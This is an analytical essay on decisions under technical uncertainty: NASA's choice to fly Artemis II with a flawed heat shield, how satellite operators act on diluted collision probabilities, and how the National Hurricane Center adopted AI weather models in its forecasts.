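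The procedure guarantees an answer, but the answer may be no. Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, became the best-known critic of the Artemis II decision. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he writes that engineers filed a formal dissent when the Orion Program changed the shield's design after the 2014 flight, and that program leaders dismissed it. He also argues that the engineers in Houston remain subservient to program managers. This is one man's account, but the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, is also concerned about the arrangement. According to NASA's announcement, the panel's 2025 report named technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges.

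### Why the Artemis I shield broke

Avcoat protects a capsule by charring and wearing away as it heats up. The Apollo capsules and the 2014 test flight used it inside a honeycomb, which was slow and difficult to make. NASA switched to large blocks mainly because they were easier to produce, according to Wattles's CNN report *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*. Artemis I was the first real re-entry for the new design.

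Orion returned by a "skip" entry, which gives more choice over where to land. It dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. NASA concluded that the heating rate fell between the dip and the final descent, but heat already inside the shield kept producing gas. The outer layer was charring too slowly to become porous, and the Avcoat beneath it wasn't porous either, so the gas could not escape. Pressure built up until the material cracked and pieces came off.

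The evidence for this diagnosis is good. Engineers cut about 200 samples from the Artemis I shield and ran 121 heating tests in eight campaigns. A few patches of the shield happened to be permeable, and none of them had cracked. Those patches had been through the same flight as the damaged areas, so the comparison comes close to a controlled experiment. Engineers also reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, which blasts samples with superheated gas. Even the critics Wattles interviewed accepted the diagnosis.

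NASA had tested the skip on the ground before Artemis I but missed the problem, because the heating rates in flight were far below the range it had tested. The higher heat in the tests quickly formed porous char, which let the gas out. This made the harsher test easier to pass, although engineers usually regard a harsher test as the cautious choice.

Camarda believes NASA had a warning. He says the independent reviewers' report includes a picture of Avcoat breaking up in a 2019 arc-jet test, and that when he raised it, Associate Administrator Amit Kshatriya replied that hindsight is 20/20.

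### Replace the shield or change the path

A new shield would have removed the known defect. *Après retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, reports that it would also have delayed the mission by at least 18 months, but gives no source for the figure. NASA told CNN that a new manufacturing process would introduce its own uncertainties.

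The other choice was to keep the shield and avoid the conditions that had cracked the first one. NASA shortened the distance Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and landing, from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700 according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026). The capsule would rise less between its two descents, come down more steeply and spend less time in the damaging range of heat.

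Safety depended on the reentry path, because the Artemis II heat shield was slightly worse than the Artemis I shield. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on the independent review team, told Wattles that about 6% of the Artemis I shield had been permeable and that none of the Artemis II shield was. NASA had made that change before it knew that permeability mattered.

Camarda and Dan Rasky, a heat shield specialist who had worked at NASA for more than 30 years, did not want astronauts to fly in this capsule. Flying it empty would have tested the new path without risking a crew, but it would also have delayed sending people around the Moon. The decision maker had to judge whether the delay was worth it.

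In December 2024 NASA announced that its teams had agreed unanimously that they could develop an acceptable case for flying with the existing shield. An independent team led by Paul Hill, who had been lead flight director for the shuttle's return to flight after Columbia, had spent three months that year reviewing the investigation and agreed with NASA about the cause of the damage. Agreement about the cause does not establish how safe the new path would be, though Hill himself told the Planetary Society in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (2026) that Artemis II would be "as safe now as it's ever been".

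Ed Pope, an expert on heat-shield materials, took NASA's decision to change the shield for Artemis III as an admission that the current one carried a known risk, according to Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry*. NASA had never denied that the shield was flawed, and the dispute was over how much danger the flaw posed on the new reentry path.

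### What the Crack Indication Tool could predict

For Artemis II, unlike for Columbia, NASA appointed a Tiger Team in Houston to do the analysis. One of the team's programs, the Crack Indication Tool, estimates whether Avcoat will begin to crack on a given path. Camarda describes it as a simplified, partly empirical model that treats heating in one dimension. He says engineers calibrated it on samples four to six inches wide, while the shield is 16.5 feet across.

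His main objection was that the tool predicts where cracks start but not how they grow, and a crew is in danger only if cracks grow until large pieces break away. Olivas conceded this limitation. It would not matter if the tool could reliably find a re-entry path on which nothing cracks, but Olivas expected the shield to crack on Artemis II, so the safety case needed other support. Engineers had tested various patterns of missing char in wind tunnels. Sensor data from Artemis I showed that a crew would have been safe despite the damage to its shield in 2022. The composite structure beneath the Avcoat had also briefly survived re-entry temperatures in tests, though nobody had designed it as a backup.

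Camarda's second objection was that the permeability of Avcoat can vary by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within a single block. Trapped gas causes the cracks, so an error of that size in the permeability makes any predicted pressure very uncertain. The Tiger Team also used Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges to show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. This method can't reveal an error in the equations, such as leaving out crack growth, because every run uses the same equations.

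He also argued that a new path with a shorter skip would do little to help, because 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces had come off in the first four minutes of re-entry. He based that figure on his reading of a chart from the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, the agency's in-house technical reviewers.

Olivas replied that the tool's predictions agreed with laboratory tests on real Avcoat, and that it had correctly recreated the conditions that led to the cracking on Artemis I. The second check is limited evidence, because the engineers already knew what had happened on Artemis I, and it is much easier to match a known result than to predict a new one. Still, the tool had been compared with a full-scale flight of the same design, and some of the later arc-jet tests used whole blocks. Crater had no comparable testing when engineers applied it to Columbia, so Camarda overstates the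 similarity between the two. He also misstates Crater's extrapolation as more than 6,000 times the size of the test pieces, while the accident board found it was 400 to 640 times.

Camarda's criticism was better supported on how little anyone knew. He wanted a "multi-physics" model that would calculate heating, gas, pressure and stress together. But he reports that the only such analysis, by a retired NASA researcher he brought into the discussion, could not predict the loss of large pieces either. NASA was therefore choosing between alternatives without a validated model of the failure it most feared, and no better tool was ready to use. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation and thought the crew would be safe, told Wattles that there was very little data to analyse and that the risk was "moderate".

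### The meeting of 8 January 2026

Jared Isaacman, NASA's new Administrator, called a three-hour meeting at headquarters in Washington less than three months before the launch. He told a television station that he wanted to gauge dissenting opinions. Camarda, Olivas and two invited journalists attended.

Camarda had expected a technical debate, but by his account Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. Camarda had one day to read hundreds of pages and was not allowed to present his case. Neither the independent review team nor the Engineering and Safety Center presented its findings. Isaacman said afterwards that the meeting had "only reaffirmed" his confidence in NASA's engineers.

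If Camarda's account is right, NASA could use the meeting to explain its decision to critics but not to test it. The formal dissent process was of little use to Camarda because it serves people inside a program, and he had left NASA in 2019. Once a decision has been made, a critic can at most persuade the Administrator to reverse it in front of reporters.

Olivas arrived with serious doubts about flying a crew. He wanted to know when the shield would crack and how deep in the atmosphere Orion would be by then. The Tiger Team's presentation, especially the match between its predictions and the laboratory tests, resolved his doubts by convincing him that the engineers understood the material well enough. He still called the shield "deviant" and said there were some things nobody could know before the flight.

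Camarda thinks that reviewers who hear mostly from the program come to share its view. He also claims that the leader of the independent review did not allow dissenting opinions in its report. Outsiders have no good way to judge this, because NASA redacted almost all of the report before releasing it. Olivas had followed the problem for years and could say which evidence changed his mind, so his change of view deserves some weight, though it would deserve more if the public could read that evidence.

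The astronauts also had a say. Reid Wiseman, the commander, had said the previous July that the heat shield would be safe if NASA kept to the new reentry path. Mission managers unanimously decided to launch, and Artemis II lifted off on 1 April.

### Nine damaged spots instead of 103

Navy divers photographed the shield in the water on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported that month that the first inspections had found much less char loss than on Artemis I, in line with the arc-jet tests. On 15 October NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed this. Engineers counted nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to OKDIARIO's *Del 103 al 9* (2026), a Spanish report on the announcement. Technicians are still taking samples and comparing laser scans of the shield from before and after the flight.

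This strongly supports NASA's explanation of the damage. Before they knew the result, the engineers had committed themselves to the theory's prediction that less time in the critical range of heat would mean less cracking. The new shield was also less permeable than the old one, so if the path had made no difference, the new shield should have come back at least as badly damaged.

Camarda's claim that a new path would do little proved wrong. If the new path had prevented only the losses after the first four minutes, and if his percentages apply to the count of damaged spots, about 41 to 46 spots should have remained.

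The safe landing is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, as were the shuttle's six safe landings after earlier foam losses. Suppose that before the flight one person put the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 10. The first expected a safe return with 99.9% probability and the second with 90%, so someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely should now favour the first by only 53% to 47%. Camarda himself thought the crew would probably come home.

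The shuttle shows how long a wrong risk estimate can last. Camarda told Wattles that in the early 1980s NASA put the chance of a fatal failure at roughly 1 in 100,000. The shuttle was lost on two of its 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. If that was the risk per flight from the start, the shuttle still had about a 70% chance of completing 24 flights safely, as it did before the loss of Challenger.

A count of damaged spots is more informative than a safe landing because it indicates how close the shield came to failing. If the same design flew the same path again, NASA would have good reason to lower its risk estimate. But that wouldn't show that its early 2026 estimate was right given the evidence available then. In public, officials had mostly described the risk in words. Lakiesha Hawkins, a senior NASA manager, felt "very confident", while Scotti said "moderate", and nobody can check whether either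 description was well calibrated.

Before the launch, Camarda said his greatest fear was that the flight would be safe and NASA's leaders would take this as proof that their decision-making was sound. Olivas disagreed with him about the launch but shared this worry. He told Wattles that "sometimes we get lucky" and that people then mistake the luck for skill.

NASA has already fitted Artemis III with more uniform and more permeable Avcoat blocks. That mission is due to fly in 2027 and will stay in low Earth orbit, so it won't test the new blocks at the speed of a return from the Moon. Artemis IV, which NASA plans to land on the Moon in 2028, may be the first crewed mission to depend on them at that speed.

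## Satellite collision avoidance: acting on a computed probability

Satellite owners make decisions far more often than NASA did about the Artemis II heat shield, and they have only days for each one, where NASA had three years. When another object is due to pass close to a satellite, analysts compute the probability that the two will collide, and the usual rule is to move the satellite if that probability is above 1 in 10,000. This is close to the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted. But a low probability can mean either that the objects will almost certainly miss each other or that nobody knows their positions well enough to tell.

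### From a radar track to a manoeuvre

The US military tracks objects in orbit with a worldwide network of radars and telescopes. In low Earth orbit, its catalogue covers objects larger than about 10 cm. Most of the sensors also serve other purposes, so analysts can ask for more observations of a worrying object but can't count on getting them. Up to three times a day, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, a Space Force unit in Dahlgren, Virginia, compares the predicted paths of active satellites with the catalogue. Its software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along each satellite's path and flags any object that enters the ellipsoid. The squadron then posts a warning for the satellite's owner on Space-Track.org.

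NASA (2026) separates this screening from risk assessment in the August edition of its collision avoidance handbook. The squadron doesn't judge whether an approach is dangerous enough to act on, so owners must do that themselves or hire someone. For NASA's uncrewed spacecraft, the Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis program (CARA) at the Goddard Space Flight Center computes the collision probability, checks whether the tracking data are good enough to support a decision, and advises the team that operates the satellite. That team decides whether to manoeuvre.

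CARA typically learns of an approach seven days ahead, and operators have to commit to a decision roughly two days ahead (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, 2019). If they act early, a small thruster burn is enough. If they wait, they may need a larger one, but new tracking data will probably show that they need none, because the risk behind most warnings drops before the closest approach. NASA offers no formula for this choice and says it often depends on who will be on shift and how much a large manoeuvre would disrupt the mission.

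A manoeuvre can also create a new danger, so NASA wants operators to submit the planned path for screening before they fly it, and to confirm that it does not raise the collision probability of any other approach above 1 in 10,000. If the other object is a working satellite, its owner has probably received the same warning, and the two satellites could manoeuvre into each other. The owners have to agree which satellite will move, and the other must keep to its published path until the danger has passed.

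### Who chose 1 in 10,000

No single authority sets the threshold for all operators. NASA describes 1 in 10,000 as a value on which the field has broadly converged, and says that a more cautious mission could choose 1 in 100,000. NASA's binding directive on collision avoidance applies only to spacecraft that it owns, develops or operates. Major satellite companies agreed on their own safety practices in 2022, and Eutelsat (2026) has published an update that more operators have joined. In June, ISO published an international standard, *Space systems* (2026), on identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions.

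Under the rule p > C/L, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 is right for an owner who thinks a collision would be 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. But the owner bears only part of the loss, because a collision can scatter thousands of fragments that threaten every other satellite in similar orbits. An owner who counts only the value of its own satellite will therefore set the threshold too high. NASA considers debris mainly to ration effort. Owners who receive more serious warnings than they can handle may use a threshold ten times as high for collisions that would produce few fragments.

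### The probability as an integral over a disc

Two objects in low orbit usually pass each other so fast that their paths are almost straight during the encounter. Analysts can therefore ignore the exact timing and view the encounter on a plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion. On this plane they draw a disc whose radius R is the sum of the two objects' radii. The objects collide if their true relative position falls inside the disc.

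Analysts have only an estimate of that position, at a distance d from the centre of the disc. They usually assume that the error follows a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is s in both directions, the collision probability is

P = ∬ (1/2πs²) · exp(−[(u − d)² + v²]/2s²) du dv, over all points with u² + v² ≤ R².

When R is small, the density barely changes across the disc, so we can multiply its value at the centre by the area πR²:

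P ≈ (R²/2s²) · exp(−d²/2s²).

Suppose the objects have a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance of 200 m.

| Uncertainty s | R²/2s² | exp(−d²/2s²) | Probability of collision | Manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 7 in a million | No |
| 141 m | 0.0025 | 0.37 | 9 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.98 | 5 in 100,000 | No |

At 141 m, the operators would have to increase the miss distance to about 520 m to meet NASA's goal for a manoeuvre, which is to reduce the collision probability to about 3 in a million.

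The computed probability depends on the analyst's data and method. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that NASA and the Defense Department can give an owner different values for the same close approach because they use different data, and that neither value is wrong. The flat-plane method becomes inaccurate when the paths curve noticeably or the uncertainty changes during the encounter. Hall, Baars and Casali (2023) designed a procedure for CARA that tests for such cases and uses slower, more accurate methods only when necessary.

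### Why worse data can look safer

When the error is 50 m, the data are good and the estimate puts the objects four standard deviations from a collision, so the low probability is reassuring. When the error is 1,000 m, the probability is also below the threshold, but only because the error covers such a large area that the small disc can contain only a tiny fraction of the total probability. Engineers call this probability dilution.

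For any estimated miss distance d, the computed probability peaks at R²/(e·d²), when s = d/√2. Beyond that point, more error lowers it. The quality of the data also caps the probability at R²/2s², its value when the objects appear to be heading straight for each other (d = 0). With R = 10 m, this cap drops below 1 in 10,000 once s exceeds about 707 m. An owner with data that poor who follows the usual rule will never manoeuvre, whatever miss distance the tracking shows.

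Errors this large are common. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017; final version 2019) reports that the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres and can grow to kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

They trace the problem to the formula, which treats a lack of knowledge about the satellites' paths as if it were chance variation in the paths themselves. If two satellites were certain to collide and one had a faulty thruster that could only push it in a random direction, a strong push would probably prevent the collision. In that case, more variation does reduce the danger. Poor tracking doesn't, because it changes only the estimate of the paths.

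### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues then show that the problem isn't limited to satellites. Suppose an analyst wants to know a fixed quantity θ, such as the true relative position of two objects, and expresses what the data x show as a probability distribution with a bounded density. Choose any level of belief short of certainty, say 99%, and any frequency short of always, say 95% of the time. The theorem states that there is a set A of possible values such that

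- θ is not in A, so the statement "θ is in A" is false, and
- the analyst will nevertheless give that statement a probability of at least 99% at least 95% of the time.

The proof starts with a small region B around the true value. Because the density is bounded, B can be made small enough that it will almost always receive less than 1% of the probability. More than 99% then lies outside B, even though the true value is inside. More data make the density taller, but a still smaller B gives the same result.

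By itself, the theorem has limited practical importance, because only someone who already knew the true value could draw B, and an analyst would rarely have a practical reason to ask about such a region. For example, an analyst who asks whether a satellite will pass above or below a piece of debris is asking about two large regions, and the theorem doesn't show that the analyst will usually be confident of the wrong answer. Balch and colleagues accept that people must check case by case whether the theorem affects a statement they care about. It does affect collision avoidance, because when two objects are going to collide, the collision disc is a tiny region around the true value.

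We can work out how often the usual rule would miss a real collision. If two objects are heading for a direct hit, any estimated miss distance is pure tracking error, and d²/2s² exceeds a value x with probability e^(−x). The computed probability stays below a threshold T when d²/2s² is larger than ln(R²/2s²T). The owner therefore fails to act with probability

2Ts²/R²,

or with certainty if this is more than 1. Balch and colleagues studied a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which CARA then used to mark high-risk events. Owners would miss about 9% of direct hits when s is ten times R and 35% when it is twenty times R, and they would miss every one above about 34 times R. At today's 1 in 10,000, with R = 10 m, they would miss 4% when s is 141 m and half when it is 500 m.

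### Is a diluted probability wrong?

Balch and colleagues conclude that Bayesians appear to be wrong to assign probabilities to fixed but unknown facts, and that frequentists appear to be right to refuse. This conclusion goes further than the theorem. A Bayesian can reply that a diluted probability is still a good forecast. If passing objects are equally likely to cross any part of the region around a satellite, and analysts state their tracking errors correctly, the computed probabilities are calibrated. Of the approaches given a probability of 5 in 100,000, about 5 in 100,000 will then end in a collision.

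The theorem concerns a different frequency, which is how often the analyst would have been confident of safety when the approach was really a collision. Both results can hold at once because a calibrated forecast can still fail to distinguish collisions from safe passes. Poor data spread the same few collisions over a great many warnings, each with a probability that looks too low to act on. Balch and colleagues concede that their work does not answer an old Bayesian complaint that a method with good long-run error rates can still give plainly counterintuitive results in a particular case.

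They propose dropping the probability as the measure of risk. Analysts would instead draw an ellipsoid around each object, large enough to contain its true position with a stated confidence, and the owner would manoeuvre if the ellipsoids overlapped. If the errors are normally distributed and the analysts know their size, ellipsoids of four standard deviations would miss at most about 0.23% of real collision courses, however poor the data.

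If both objects in our example are equally uncertain, the ellipsoids overlap in all three cases, so this guarantee would require the owner to move even in the case with good data and a probability of 7 in a million. When s is 1,000 m, the owner would have to move for any object with an estimated miss distance of up to about 5.7 km. Balch and colleagues expect careful operators to collect more tracking data before moving, which would shrink the ellipsoids.

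### NASA's reply and what operators do

Hejduk and colleagues, writing for CARA, agree that a low diluted probability is not evidence of safety. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but only because few pairs of cars are. In their scheme, a probability above the threshold always means danger, because it is high despite any dilution. A low probability means safety if it comes from good data, but supports no conclusion if the data are poor.

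In that last case they recommend doing nothing. They start by assuming that the objects will miss, and ask for positive evidence before a satellite moves. This puts the burden of proof on the people who suspect danger, an approach the Columbia board criticised. But caution has greater drawbacks here, because a cautious rule applies to thousands of approaches, and each manoeuvre interrupts the mission and carries a small risk that a thruster will stick.

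They measured how much extra work more cautious rules would create, using about 11,000 approaches to twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018. They tested a maximum-probability rule, which replaces a diluted probability with the highest one the formula could give if better tracking reduced the error but left the miss distance unchanged. In our example with s = 1,000 m, the rule would raise the probability from 5 in 100,000 to 9 in 10,000, and the satellite would move. They also tested a version of the ellipsoid rule with 95% confidence.

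| Time before closest approach | Usual threshold | Maximum probability | Ellipsoid overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 manoeuvres | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

These figures cover only events in the dilution region. Hejduk and colleagues thought operators could perhaps tolerate twice as many manoeuvres, but not after a new military radar had multiplied the number of tracked objects. They considered seven times as many manoeuvres unworkable.

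They also argued that owners already accept a much larger risk from debris that nobody can track. By their figures, about 500,000 pieces were at least 1 cm across, large enough to destroy most satellites, while the catalogue held about 22,000 objects. This argument is weaker, because owners who can't avoid most of the danger still have reason to consider the part they can avoid. The value of an extra manoeuvre depends on how much risk it removes, and if the probabilities are calibrated, a manoeuvre in response to a diluted warning removes very little on average. An owner who must decide now and has only the diluted probability is therefore right to use it like any other, as CARA does.

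Balch's group and NASA agree that an owner who still has time should get better data. NASA also tells owners to check first whether the data can support any decision. If nobody has observed an object for so long that its predicted path is mostly guesswork, a manoeuvre could as easily raise the risk of collision as lower it. NASA also advises owners to act whenever the estimated miss distance is smaller than the objects' combined radius, regardless of the size of the error. It lists the method of Balch and colleagues among the more conservative alternatives and encourages owners to use such methods if they find them suitable. The commercial service Satcat offers a maximum-probability estimate for diluted cases, according to its documentation on *risk metrics*.

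### A competition to predict the final number

Owners would find it easier to wait if they knew how the computed risk was likely to change. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (2020) describes a two-month public competition in which the European Space Agency tested whether machine learning could predict this. The 96 teams, which included students, aerospace engineers and companies, made 862 submissions. For each close approach, they had to predict the final computed risk from the data available up to two days before the closest point, roughly when an owner has to commit to a manoeuvre.

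Most approaches end with a negligible risk, so a program that always predicted "safe" would be right nearly every time. The organisers therefore scored entries mainly on the dangerous cases. They took the squared error in the predicted risk for approaches whose final risk was above 1 in a million, and divided it by the F2 score, which measures how well the entry separated those approaches from the rest. The F2 score penalises a missed danger more than a false alarm. The choice is a value judgment of the kind Karaca describes.

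The naive baseline repeated the last risk value before the cut-off, and even the best entries improved on it only modestly. One likely reason is that the last value already reflects all the tracking so far. Much of the change after that comes from later observations, whose results can't be predicted from past warnings.

The teams were also predicting the final computed risk, not whether the objects would collide, so even a perfect entry would have reproduced any error in that calculation. Real collisions are too rare to provide the many examples a learning system would need, and their rarity also meant that Hejduk and colleagues had to rely on studies and simulations when they set policy. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* presents the results as a guide to problems that researchers must solve before machine learning can be useful in collision avoidance. In 2026 NASA still recommends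 the computed probability as the main measure of risk.

### Constellations that move themselves

Automation has gone much further in the decision than in the analysis. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites use an autonomous system that starts a manoeuvre when the collision probability passes a set threshold. No person approves each manoeuvre, so the system does not have a human in the loop. In its 1 July 2026 report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) gives the threshold as 3 in 10 million, about 330 times stricter than the usual 1 in 10,000. It says it also uses criteria based on miss distance.

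From December 2025 to May 2026, the first generation of satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and the second made 142,015. Together they averaged about 1,140 a day. Earlier totals come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and the trade publication Space Intel Report.

| Six months to the end of | Starlink manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
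| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The rise alone doesn't show that orbits have become more dangerous. SpaceX lowered its threshold in the period when the count nearly tripled, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. The constellation has also grown, from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

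A threshold this low largely solves the problem of dilution. In our example, all three probabilities are well above 3 in 10 million, so a Starlink satellite would move each time. When R is 10 m and s is 1,000 m, it would fail to move for 0.6% of direct hits, while a satellite using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not move for any of them. No single threshold detects collisions at a consistent rate, which is why Balch and colleagues called the pursuit of small probabilities unproductive, but a very low threshold keeps the failure rate small over the range of errors that operators usually face.

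A threshold of 3 in 10 million leads to a very large number of unnecessary manoeuvres. If the collision probability had been exactly at the threshold each time, all 207,152 manoeuvres together would have prevented about 0.06 collisions. The real figure is probably higher, since some approaches must have been far above the threshold. Few operators could manoeuvre this often if people had to plan each manoeuvre.

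The threshold also leaves some risk. A million approaches that each carry a probability of 1 in 10 million would together have nearly a 10% chance of producing a collision, and the system would not manoeuvre to avoid any of them. Hugh Lewis, who studies space debris, told Space.com that SpaceX is doing "an excellent job" but warned that collisions may happen despite all the manoeuvres.

A low threshold gives less protection when the uncertainty is understated. Suppose the true uncertainty in our example is 141 m, but the other satellite's operator is overconfident and the combined figure comes out at 40 m. The computed probability drops from 9 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 million, and even a Starlink satellite does not maneuver. SpaceX reports that some operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties, and that some have submitted paths that are physically impossible for their satellites.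 Others, including many Chinese and Russian operators, often share no predicted paths.

### What people still decide

People at SpaceX choose the threshold, and so decide in advance how much risk to accept for the whole constellation. They also negotiated with other operators hundreds of times in the latest six months. When another company's satellite has to pass through Starlink's orbits, the usual agreement makes that company responsible for avoiding collisions well before an encounter and Starlink responsible closer to it, while there is still time to act if the other satellite hasn't moved. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times.

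Negotiation could probably prevent many of the manoeuvres. The ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often were all satellites with known operators, and they accounted for about 13,500 manoeuvres. One Chinese satellite caused 1,809. But SpaceX says many operators do not list consistent contact details, and when its staff cannot reach the owner in a dangerous case, SpaceX moves its own satellite.

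When satellites steer themselves, NASA says ground controllers should still be able to pause or abort any manoeuvre the software has planned, and to suspend automatic avoidance while another operator moves its satellite. They can do this only if they learn of the plan in time. The military screens paths every eight hours, so a plan that just misses one round may take up to 16 hours to check. NASA therefore asks operators to announce automatic manoeuvres at least 16 hours ahead and to carry them out as announced unless safety requires a change, even if the software later finds a more efficient path.

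Outsiders have a harder time judging whether the people in charge have chosen well. SpaceX publishes its manoeuvre counts because it committed to do so when it applied to the Commission for its licences, but few other operators have to report theirs. The company wants the same rule for everyone, which would also serve its own interests by making competitors disclose as much as it does. It has also asked regulators to examine the quality of the predicted paths that operators publish. Checking whether the uncertainties behind manoeuvre decisions were right requires comparing predicted positions with actual ones, because manoeuvre counts show only how often satellites moved.

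## Hurricane forecasting: AI models and human forecasters, 2025 and 2026

After each hurricane season, the US National Hurricane Center in Miami checks every storm position and wind speed it forecast against what happened, and publishes the errors. It does the same for the computer models its forecasters consult. So when Google DeepMind released a machine-learning hurricane model in June 2025, the Center could compare the model's accuracy with that of its own forecasters and of the models they had used for years. By October 2026, the Center trusted the model enough to follow it on Hurricane Isaias, when most physics-based models predicted a different landfall.

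Models produce predictions, which forecasters call guidance. A hurricane specialist at the National Hurricane Center uses the guidance to write the official forecast. State and local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation.

### Three hours to write a forecast

The specialist issues a new forecast every six hours and has three hours to prepare it. The forecast for the noon cycle (Universal Time) goes out at 3 p.m., but the noon run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US weather model, isn't ready until about 4 p.m. The Center therefore uses the 6 a.m. run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at noon (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). The specialist may also have aircraft and satellite data that are newer than the run.

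The official forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its intensity (maximum sustained wind) at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The specialist also publishes a discussion, about a page long, that explains which models he or she followed and what is still uncertain. The Center draws a cone around the forecast track, sized so that two-thirds of its own errors over the previous five years would fall inside. For Atlantic storms in 2026, that means a circle with a radius of 95 nautical miles (176 km) three days ahead and 200 nautical miles five days ahead.

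For any given time, the centre of the storm should be outside the cone's circle in about one in three forecasts, and the damage can reach well beyond the centre. The cone is also the same width whether the models all agree or scatter. Forecasters mention the difference in their discussion, but a mayor who looks only at the cone won't see it.

The Center issues watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or a storm surge, and warnings about 36 hours before. A large evacuation takes time to organise, so officials often have to act on forecasts for two or three days ahead.

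### Physics-based and learned models

A physics-based model solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps, which takes a supercomputer hours. Developers train a learned model on past weather until it can accurately predict a later state of the atmosphere from the present one without solving those equations.

DeepMind trained its model on two archives, according to the Miami meteorologist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). One was ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and the other was an international collection of storm tracks and wind speeds. The trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on an ordinary laptop. It still depends on physics, because each forecast starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere that the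 European Centre's physics-based system produces.

The European Centre also runs a machine-learning model called AIFS. In 2025 it predicted hurricane tracks better than both the Centre's physics-based model and the official forecast, but its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple baseline built from past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. Lowry attributes much of the weakness in intensity forecasts to the ERA5 dataset, which is too coarse to capture a hurricane's small core, and to training that minimises average error.

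Training a model to minimize squared error can make its predicted storms too weak. Suppose the model can't tell which of two places a storm's core will reach, and the wind will be 140 knots at one and 20 knots at the other. Predicting 80 knots at both gives the smallest expected squared error, although neither place will have 80-knot wind. DeepMind avoided much of this problem by adding recorded peak winds to the training data. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told CNN that his staff had helped Google train on the analyses the Center makes after each storm, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*.

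A forecaster who trusted AIFS's wind speed forecasts because it predicted storm tracks well would have badly underestimated the strength of many storms. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, but it applies only to the model's single run, not to its ensemble.

### Many runs and many models

An ensemble is a set of runs, called members, of the same model from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters use the spread of the results to judge how uncertain a forecast is. If 40 of 50 members produce a Category 5 hurricane, the ensemble probability of that outcome is 80%. Category 5 is the highest category, with winds of at least 137 knots (157 mph).

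An 80% probability estimated from 50 ensemble members has a standard error, from chance alone, of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 6 percentage points. In 2026 DeepMind began to offer up to 1,000 members, which reduces the error to about 1 point. The larger ensemble helps most with rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1% probability will be missing from all 50 members about 60% of the time, since 0.99^50 ≈ 0.6, but almost never from all 1,000.

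Adding members to an ensemble can't correct an error in the model, as with the Monte Carlo runs for Orion's heat shield. Only comparing the ensemble's forecasts with many real storms can show whether outcomes given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

The Center's forecasters have such a record for one kind of probability, the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. They made 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, although storms formed somewhat more often than predicted when forecasters gave a 70 to 90% chance.

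A consensus aid combines different models, usually by averaging them. If n models have errors of typical size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

σ · √(r + (1 − r)/n).

If five models each have a typical error of σ and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 0.92σ, so combining them gains little. With a correlation of 0.4, the error falls to 0.72σ. A learned model can therefore improve a consensus even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as it tends to be wrong about different storms.

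The Center's most trusted aid, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights models by their past performance and is designed to correct their known biases. A plain average is less useful when the models split into two groups, because it can produce a track that neither group predicts.

### From first trial to official guidance

The DeepMind model had its first major real-time test in August 2025 with Hurricane Erin. James Franklin, a former head of the Center's hurricane specialists, found that it had the best track forecasts for the first three days and came very close on intensity, according to CBS News' *Google's AI hurricane model impresses in first real-time test with Hurricane Erin*. On the model's public website, Google still told visitors to rely on the Center's official forecasts. Franklin expected the model to play a role in those forecasts "by next year".

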